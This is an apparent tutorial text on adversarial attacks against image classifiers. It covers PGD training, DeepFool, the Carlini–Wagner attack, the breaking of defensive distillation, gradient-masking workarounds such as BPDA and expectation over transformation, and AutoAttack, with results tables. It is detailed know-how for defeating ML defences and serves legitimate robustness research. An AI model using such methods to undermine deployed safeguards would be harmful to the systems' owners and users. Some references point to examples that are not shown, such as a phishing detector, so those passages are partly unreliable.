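Adversarial training aims to find weights that give a low loss on the worst input within the budget. Mądry and colleagues treated this as one problem, in which the inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network and the outer minimisation is training. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

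If the maximum loss within the budget around an image is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in that region, so the region contains no adversarial example. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD gives only the highest loss it found, which may be lower.

In each training step, the procedure runs PGD on a batch of images with the weights held fixed. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, treating them as ordinary training data. The attack doesn't need restarts within a batch because the next pass through the data begins from new random points.

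This update doesn't account for how the worst input changes with the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if there is a single worst input, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at that input. They acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions don't strictly hold, since ReLU networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima.

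In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found an error in the argument of Mądry and colleagues, who had stated that the gradient at any worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which following that direction raises the worst-case loss, however small the step. This can happen when several inputs tie for worst, because lowering the loss at one can raise it at another. Their corrected method made faster and steadier progress early in training on CIFAR-10. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a common rescaling of activations, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

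Using more attack steps in training doesn't always improve robustness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, and their accuracy under attack on one benchmark was 27.3% with one step, 30.2% with three, and 29.8% with five. The ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were also trained with three steps, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

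### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against an attack with 40 steps of size 0.01, and their CIFAR-10 network against one with seven steps of size 2/255. The table shows how accuracy fell as the test attack grew stronger.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | not given | 50.0% |
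| PGD, 20 steps | not given | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | not given |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | not given |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | not given |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | not given |

Without adversarial training, the same CIFAR-10 architecture classified 95.2% of clean images correctly but only 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. A copy trained on FGSM images scored 95.1% under FGSM but zero under PGD, an early example of one-step training failing. Later networks have done considerably better on CIFAR-10.

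In the MNIST tests, 40 steps of 0.01 could change a pixel by at most 0.4, but its allowed range was 0.6 wide. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy when the attack used 100 steps.

Network size affected the results of training against PGD. Very small networks learned to give every image the same label, although the same architectures became accurate with ordinary training. A robust boundary must stay outside a box around each image, so it needs a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the images.

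The first layer of the robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three applied a threshold to the brightness of individual pixels. Since most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, a threshold removes much of the effect of a brightness shift of up to 0.3. When the team built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

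Attacks on one network can also make it disagree with another. When PGD images were computed on a second copy of the CIFAR-10 network, trained from different initial weights, the first copy classified 64.2% of them correctly and misclassified about 36%. If the second copy was as vulnerable to its own attack as the first was to its own, it misclassified about half of the images, so the two copies gave different labels to at least about 14% of them.

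### Does PGD stand for all first-order attacks?

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks.

Their main evidence came from running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The searches had reached different local maxima, since their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them.

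If none of 100,000 random starts on an image reaches a much higher peak than the rest, that is good evidence that another start would gain little. With 95% confidence, fewer than about three in 100,000 starts would reach such a peak. But that figure measures the share of the box's volume from which PGD climbs to such a peak, and a region can be nearly as wide as the box yet fill very little of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a box with sides 1% shorter has only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume, so random starts could miss a region that large.

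Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. They argued that attackers would also have trouble finding them, and compared this with cryptography, which considers only attackers with limited computing power. The comparison gives their argument too much credit, since the evidence that the peaks are hard to find came from repeated runs of one search method.

The final losses from different starting points don't cluster in every network. Mosbach and colleagues attacked a network trained with clean logit pairing, using 10,000 random starts per digit image. For some images, only a few of those starts led to a misclassification.

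An input with a high loss can also still have the correct label. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has a probability below 10%, so another class must have a higher one. Between 0.69 and 2.30, the loss alone doesn't determine the label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that an attack can therefore fail even if it finds the highest loss. Suppose that for one input within the budget, the model gives the correct class a probability of 11% and every other class less, for a loss of 2.21. For another input within the budget, it gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, for a loss of 0.71. An attack that maximizes the loss would choose the first input, although only the second is misclassified.

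Robey and colleagues instead maximise a wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, separately for each wrong class. A perfect search with this objective finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, but a gradient search can stop at a lower local maximum and miss it.

Taken literally, the conjecture also has counterexamples. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, restored some of the information about the derivatives' sizes that a sign step discards. They tested this on an MNIST network that Mądry's group had offered as a public challenge. PGD with 200 steps and 50 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 89.49%, and another first-order attack with Liu and Tsang's change reduced it to 88.35%. Gowal and colleagues reduced it to 88.21% by tuning PGD itself. On the CIFAR-10 network, their separate searches for each wrong class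 reduced accuracy to 44.03%, not far below the original 45.8%. PGD therefore gave a good estimate of what stronger gradient attacks would find on these two networks, but the networks with penalised logits show that one can't assume this elsewhere.

Small ReLU networks can be checked exactly for adversarial examples. Such a network is linear once the on/off state of every unit is fixed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) gave each undecided unit a binary variable and used a solver that searches the combinations, ruling out most of them with bounds. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

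On a PGD-trained MNIST network with two layers of 200 units, PGD found errors for 9.03% of the digits at ε = 0.1, while an exact solver found them for 9.74%. The gap was much wider for a convolutional network trained with another robust method. At ε = 0.4, PGD found errors for 39.22% of the digits and the solver for 48.98%, so PGD would put the network's robust accuracy at 60.8% when it is actually 51.0%. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was only just within ε. These misses show that resistance to PGD doesn't prove robustness, but they don't refute a conjecture about first-order attacks, because the solver isn't a first-order attack.

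### What the path of an attack reveals

Robust accuracy measures only whether attacks succeed, but PGD also produces a path of intermediate inputs. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) shows mathematically that progress along this path depends on both the length of the steps and how well their directions align. Two steps of length 1 move the input a distance of 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they are opposite. A network can therefore withstand a short attack because the steps partly cancel, even though a better-directed path might break it.

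A sharp turn between PGD's first two steps can be a warning sign of catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* reports that during such overfitting, the cosine between the first two gradients falls to about zero, so the second step is almost at right angles to the first.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) examined whether such measurements can indicate how robust a network is. The experiment used one small convolutional architecture and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts.

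| Training | Clean images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded one path for each of 3,000 correctly classified images per network, at a budget of 0.1. The loss rose in much the same way in the two adversarially trained networks, reaching final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Because these two networks' robust accuracies are nearly 60 points apart, Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish levels of robustness.

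That gap exists only at ε = 0.2, though. Durgule recorded the curves at 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies differ by just over two points, so similar curves should be expected. The experiment does show that paths within a small budget can be poor evidence of what happens within a larger one, as can robust accuracy at the small budget.

The average cosine between successive gradients at the start of the path was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network was slightly more robust at the small budget and far more robust at the large one. A network can therefore be robust even when the gradient direction changes a lot between steps, so a low cosine isn't enough to diagnose gradient masking.

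Durgule found that the networks differed most clearly in the number of steps before the label first changed. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, while many images kept their label through all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. This measure shows when failures happen, but the share of images that keep their label is almost the same thing as robust accuracy. From the accuracies at ε = 0.1, roughly 85% of the initially correct images should keep their label on one adversarially trained network and 89% on the other, so this measure can't separate those two by much either.

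All the attacks in the study were versions of PGD, so even the 68.24% is an upper bound. The low cosine in that network could reflect real resistance or a loss surface that PGD searches poorly. Distinguishing the two would require a different kind of attack.

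## Minimum-distance attacks and the failure of defensive distillation

PGD searches within a fixed distance of the original input. Minimum-distance attacks look for the nearest wrongly labelled input, and the best-known early examples are DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner used theirs to break defensive distillation, a defence that had seemed to cut an attack's success rate from 96% to under 1%.

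### The shortest step to a straight boundary

Take a linear classifier with two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign decides the label. The boundary is where the score is zero. A change r alters the score by w·r, so it reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). For a given length, a change reduces a positive score fastest if it points directly against w, and the score then falls by ‖w‖ per unit of length. The shortest change is therefore

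r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. With weights (3, 4) and a score of 5, ‖w‖ is also 5, so the step is (−0.6, −0.8), of length 1. It lowers the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, exactly to the boundary.

Under the L-infinity norm, both components should move by the same amount, 5/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.71, which is the smallest ε for which an FGSM step works.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula to deep networks repeatedly until the label changes. At each step, it treats the network as linear around the current point, with the gradient in place of w, and moves to the boundary of that linear approximation.

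Suppose the score is x² + y² − 1, so the boundary is a circle of radius 1, and the search starts at a distance of 2 from the centre. The score there is 3 and the gradient has length 4, so the first step is 3/4 = 0.75 long. The next two are about 0.225 and 0.025. The three steps together cover 0.9997 of the true distance of 1, which leaves the point just outside the circle. DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2% to move the point across.

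When the boundary is a circle, every DeepFool step points at the nearest boundary point, but with other shapes the search can end at a point farther away. If the boundary is the ellipse x² + 4y² = 4 and the search starts at (2, 2), DeepFool ends up about 1.45 away, but the nearest boundary point is 1.42 away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

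With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest rival class. For example, a rival that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 4 is an estimated 0.5 away, which is closer than one that trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 1.

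The table shows the average L2 norm of the change as a fraction of the image's L2 norm, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy's L-BFGS search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not given |

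The comparison is unfair to FGSM because DeepFool found a separate distance for each image, whereas FGSM used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. FGSM also isn't designed for the L2 norm, though DeepFool's changes were still two to three times smaller than FGSM's under L-infinity. Compared with L-BFGS, DeepFool's main advantage was speed.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained networks for five more epochs on attacked images. Training on DeepFool's images made the MNIST networks about 50% more robust by DeepFool's own measure, while training on FGSM's images, which had larger changes, sometimes made networks less robust. Doubling or tripling the size of DeepFool's changes reduced the benefit. The researchers suspected that large changes can turn a digit into a different one, so the network learns from a wrong label.

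### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy's formulation, distance plus a weighted penalty, and replaced its cross-entropy loss with a margin on the logits. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here Zᵢ is the logit of class i. With κ = 0, the penalty is the amount by which the target's logit falls below the largest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is at least as large. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ.

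**Valid pixels.** The search doesn't adjust the pixels directly. It adjusts an unrestricted variable v for each one and sets

x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

which always lies between 0 and 1. When v is 0 the pixel is 0.5, and when v is 2 it is 0.98. Carlini and Wagner used this substitution because clipping interferes with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, such as Adam, the one they preferred. It turned out to matter little. For random target classes on MNIST, clipping after every step gave changes about 2% shorter.

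**The constant c.** In the linear example with weights (3, 4) and a score of 5, moving a distance d towards the boundary leaves a margin of 5 − 5d. The attack's objective, d² + c(5 − 5d), is smallest at d = 2.5c, so with c = 0.25 the search stops at 0.625 and the label doesn't change. The smallest c that works is 0.4, which takes the search exactly to the boundary at a distance of 1. This value isn't known for a real network, so the attack finds it by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each.

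A very large c would also change the label, but the early steps would then follow the direction in which the margin falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes to the image.

The margin works better than cross-entropy because its derivative with respect to the correct class's lead stays the same size as the search approaches the boundary. If a two-class network's logit for the correct class is 14 higher than the other, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that lead is less than a millionth in size. At the boundary, where the lead is zero, it is one half. The margin's derivative is 1 at both points. Carlini and Wagner measured a similar contrast in real networks, with average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial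 example. A value of c large enough to move a cross-entropy search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the boundary.

They compared seven attack objectives on MNIST. With random target classes, attacks using the logit margin or cross-entropy always succeeded, but cross-entropy needed changes 25% larger than the logit margin did. Attacks using the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

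The attack also found closer adversarial examples than DeepFool did. For the easiest wrong class, its average L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. DeepFool alone would have made the CIFAR-10 network look five times as robust. However, the attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

Carlini and Wagner built versions for two other norms. The L-infinity version penalises every component that exceeds a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold, because penalising only the largest component makes the search oscillate. The L0 version minimises the number of changed pixels by repeatedly running the L2 attack and restoring the pixel that contributes least.

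### How defensive distillation trains a network

Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defence. The procedure divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but almost exactly a third each at T = 100.

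1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded probabilities to discourage overfitting. They also showed that, for given logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input. Returning to T = 1 doesn't change the weights, so they thought the lower sensitivity would remain, but they said this needed further analysis.

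Papernot et al. tested defensive distillation with their own attack, which uses gradients to choose a few pixels and changes each by a large amount. The attack stopped after changing 112 input values, or 14% of an MNIST digit. For each network, they tried to turn 100 images into each of the nine wrong classes. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

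They also reported that the average share of a digit that an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. The second figure is almost exactly the attack's cut-off, so it probably reflects searches that reached the limit without finding an adversarial example, rather than distances to adversarial examples.

Papernot and colleagues argued that it wasn't clear how an attacker who knew about defensive distillation could adapt to it, but they warned that other attacks might still work. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped FGSM.

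### Why the attacks failed, and how to repair them

During training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. The average sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Setting T back to 1 after training removes the division but leaves the large logits. If the correct class's logit would lead by 5 in an ordinary network, it leads by about 500 in the distilled one, and another class's probability is around 10⁻²¹⁷. Networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can't represent a value that small, so the probability and its gradient both become zero.

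Papernot and colleagues had measured the same effect, an instance of gradient masking, and taken it as evidence of a smoother model. The distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which is largest, so every input keeps the same label and the same distance from the decision boundary. Scale also matters in searches for disagreement, because two networks whose logits differ by a factor of 100 can still agree on every label.

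Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence by slightly modifying Papernot's attack. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It also succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for distilled networks.

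Their full attack doesn't need this repair, because it never uses the softmax. It succeeded on every image under all three norms. The table gives average distances for random target classes, with the distilled networks trained at T = 100.

| Norm and data | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
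| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Pixels changed, MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| Pixels changed, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no protection. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where two of the distances nearly doubled. But an L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each component by less than 3/255, which is still very hard to see. Temperature, which was supposed to provide the protection, had almost no correlation with the average distance (−0.05) across MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100.

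Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raising κ so that the target class's logit exceeded all others by a wide margin, and passed them to the distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder. Dividing the distilled network's logits by T did not make FGSM effective, and they couldn't explain why.

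*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists defensive distillation among the available defences but describes it as insufficient on its own.

### What a smallest distance measures

Minimum adversarial distance can distinguish networks that have the same test accuracy. Tanay and colleagues altered the first layer of their house-number network much as they had altered their digit classifier. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 distance fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

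A failed search is also easier to notice when there is no budget. The search could in principle turn the image into a picture of something else, so a wrongly labelled input almost always exists, and an attack that returns nothing has almost certainly failed. Any distance an attack does return is only an upper bound on the true minimum, as the gap between the distances found by DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack shows.

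As with PGD, exact methods can remove this uncertainty for small networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification to construct adversarial examples that are provably the nearest possible. They used these examples to show that one form of adversarial training increased the true minimum distance 4.2-fold.

A classifier with a larger average distance can still be less robust at a particular budget. Suppose classifier A has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 on four images, and classifier B has 0.4 on all of them. A's average is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, but at a budget of 0.3, B has a robust accuracy of 100% and A has only 50%. At a budget of 0.5, B drops to zero and A stays at 50%. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that the ranking of two classifiers by robust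 accuracy can reverse any number of times as the budget grows.

Such reversals are common in practice. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. One network, trained against L-infinity attacks, had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for another trained against attacks in three norms. But the second network scored slightly higher over the whole range of budgets, at 60.4 against 59.5 on a scale where 100 means matching the best distance found for every image.

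Scionis and colleagues compute whole curves by combining several newer minimum-distance attacks, using a total of 4,000 to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, whereas Carlini and Wagner's settings allowed 200,000 gradient steps per image. One of the newer attacks adapts PGD by shrinking the budget after each success and enlarging it after each failure.

Every curve depends on the choice of norm. The defence that ranked first under L-infinity in their study ranked in the bottom half under L2. A longer change also does not always look larger to people. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows a horse that remains easy to recognise after an L2 change of 1.2, and concludes that the direction of a change matters as much as its length.

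## AutoAttack and defences that only appeared robust

Defensive distillation seemed to work because it disabled the gradients that attacks relied on, but it did not remove the adversarial examples. Two years later such defences had become common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) then combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed suite that needs no tuning. AutoAttack lowered nearly every robustness figure checked in the paper and became the standard test, but it also overestimates the robustness of some newer defences.

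### What a failed attack means

Robust accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are real. Adding another attack can therefore only lower the estimate.

Evaluators should therefore combine attacks image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on four images out of ten, with one image in common. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the model on seven images, so the estimate should be 30%.

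Nobody can compute the exact figure for large networks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Nine defences from one conference

The nine defences came from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued, without proof, that their defences were robust to white-box attackers. The table gives each defence's accuracy, without added adversarial training, under the strongest attack that Athalye and colleagues ran on it. The L-infinity budget of 0.031 is about 8/255.

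| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Data and budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Missing or wrong | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Missing or wrong, partly random | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | Missing or wrong | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
| Random pruning of activations | Random | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
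| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 0.005 | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 15% |

(The L2 figures are lengths normalised by the number of pixels, so they aren't comparable with the L2 budgets elsewhere.)

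The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks didn't weaken their claims. One defence, Defense-GAN, was only partly broken. It replaces each input with a similar image from a generative model before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that the generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would pass through unchanged. The real version reproduces them imperfectly, which spoils many of the attacks, so its remaining 55% accuracy is partly due to the defence working less well than designed.

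### Gradients through rounding and randomness

Some defences insert a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the derivative is zero and gives the attack no direction in which to change the pixel. Yet moving the pixel to 0.56 would change the value the classifier receives to 0.6.

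The remedy is to run the real defence forwards and pretend on the way back that it was something smoother. If a preprocessing step g returns nearly the same image that it received, its slope is roughly 1 on average, so the attacker can use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

In the example, the attacker computes the network's gradient at the rounded value of 0.5 and applies the step to the unrounded 0.52. A few steps in the same direction carry the pixel past 0.55, and the rounded value changes. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For operations other than rounding, the attacker picks a different smooth substitute. The attacker uses the substitute only in the backward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

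Thermometer encoding shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack used. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 at ten levels becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under their own attack, but BPDA reduced this to zero. They reported 80% with adversarial training added, but the network had learned to resist a weak attack, and BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding.

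A randomised defence can give a different gradient on each run, because each run uses a new draw of the randomness. The attacker can average the gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. If a derivative averages 0.1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1, a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. An average of 20 draws has the right sign 67% of the time, and an average of 100 draws 84%.

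One of the nine defences resized each image at random and padded it to 331 by 331 pixels, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small fixed set of these, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. But an attacker can sample new combinations at every step instead of going through them all. This brought accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten runs out of ten.

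Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

The thermometer paper already showed the second sign. The defended model was 67% accurate on adversarial examples made using another network, but 80% accurate under the designers' white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been weak.

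The signs are useful for raising suspicion, but they aren't conclusive. A badly configured attack can produce them on an ordinary model, as happened with the phishing detector on which PGD took steps too short to use its budget. Their absence is inconclusive too. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every kind of masking. They were mainly concerned with defences that inject random noise.

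### Auto-PGD's step size

PGD leaves the step size to the user, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. Auto-PGD, the basis of two of AutoAttack's four parts, needs only a number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. With 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

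- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best value found so far hasn't improved since.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best input it has found. It takes long steps early on to explore the feasible set, then shorter ones to approach the most promising local maximum. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

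In the earlier overshooting example, plain PGD ended up alternating between shifts of 0.02 and 0.03, on either side of a peak at 0.025. Neither move raises the loss, so Auto-PGD would cut the step from 0.01 to 0.005, and the next step (ignoring momentum) would land on the peak.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy as the objective, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. Mean robust accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that most often did best. Changing Auto-PGD's objective from cross-entropy to the one described next reduced the mean to 48.5%, so the objective mattered far more than the step size.

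### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where z_y is the correct class's logit. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If the second logit rises to 4, the loss rises to −0.25. It becomes positive only when the label is wrong.

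Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5 because the factor cancels. It also cancels in the gradient. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. With cross-entropy, the same multiplication would make the gradient vanish, as happened in distilled networks.

The Carlini–Wagner margin also avoids the softmax, but it grows with the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using it gave robust accuracies up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss on some networks, and never more than 5 points lower. The DLR loss, however, needs at least three classes, and the targeted version that AutoAttack uses needs at least four.

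### The other two attacks

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-distance attack that, like DeepFool, treats the decision boundary as locally flat. AutoAttack runs it against one target class at a time, because estimating the boundaries with all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every step would take too much memory and time.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it from working. It tries random changes to the input and keeps those that move the model's scores closer to a misclassification. It is usually weaker than a gradient attack on a model whose gradients are reliable.

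AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, targeted FAB, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Each attack runs only on the images for which every previous attack failed to fool the model. The two targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

The table shows why four different attacks are better than one. It gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 or 0.031, alongside the figure from each defence's own paper.

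| Defence | No attack | Own paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
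| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

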